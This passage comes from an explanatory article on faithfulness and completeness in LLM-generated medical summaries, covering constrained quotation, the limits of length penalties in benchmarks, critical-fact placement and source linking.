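The constraint made almost every quotation exact, but it didn't help the models quote the right passage. Signé and colleagues acknowledge that the model still decides what to quote. The few inexact quotations seem to occur when the model writes the opening bracket as part of a longer token, so the constraint never starts.

The loss of fluency was small. ROUGE-L fell by at most 0.025 on these questions, though no human raters assessed the answers. Speed fell more on long medical documents, where an answer took about six seconds instead of two.

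The questions came from a general reading test, not from maintenance manuals, and most, such as what supplemented radar in the 1980s, had short answers. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the method would include every step and warning in a repair procedure.

Even an exact quotation can reverse the meaning of its source. The warfarin note contains the words "take aspirin", so the constraint would allow a model to write "He should [take aspirin]". A program could prevent this by allowing the model to quote only whole sentences, but the model could still leave out the sentence with the ban on aspirin.

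### Short answers and links to the source

A summary that avoids omissions by including everything can still fail the reader. Suppose it lists 40 facts from a hospital record, and the ban on aspirin is number 31. A nurse who has time to read only the first ten will never see the ban.

Scores for overall completeness can encourage long-winded answers. To avoid this, *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* instead scores whether an answer covers each part of the user's question. HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for length, and LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmarks, lists the length-adjusted score as the standard one. But a length penalty that treats all words alike also discourages a model from adding a four-word warning.

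Experts also write selectively. The physicians who answered *ClinConsensus* questions met only 34% of the criteria, a smaller share than any of the 11 models. The comparison is rough because different graders scored the physicians and the models. Still, either the physicians left out a lot that mattered or many of the criteria weren't necessary for a good answer. The second is probably at least part of the explanation.

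A sensible compromise is to require every critical fact, put those facts first and limit the length of the rest. A medical summary could have a fixed place for allergies and forbidden drugs, with "none recorded" when the record mentions none. An empty field would then show the reader that something was missing. Testers can also check whether each critical fact appears in the first few lines.

Links from each statement to its source help readers check what a summary says and see the surrounding text. A doctor who followed a link from "discharged on warfarin" to the original note would find the ban on aspirin two sentences later. In a record of 580 sentences, the ban might be many pages away, and no link would lead there because the summary omits it. The system could also list important source sentences that the summary doesn't cite, but it would first have to identify them. A carer who receives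 only a printed summary can't follow the links.
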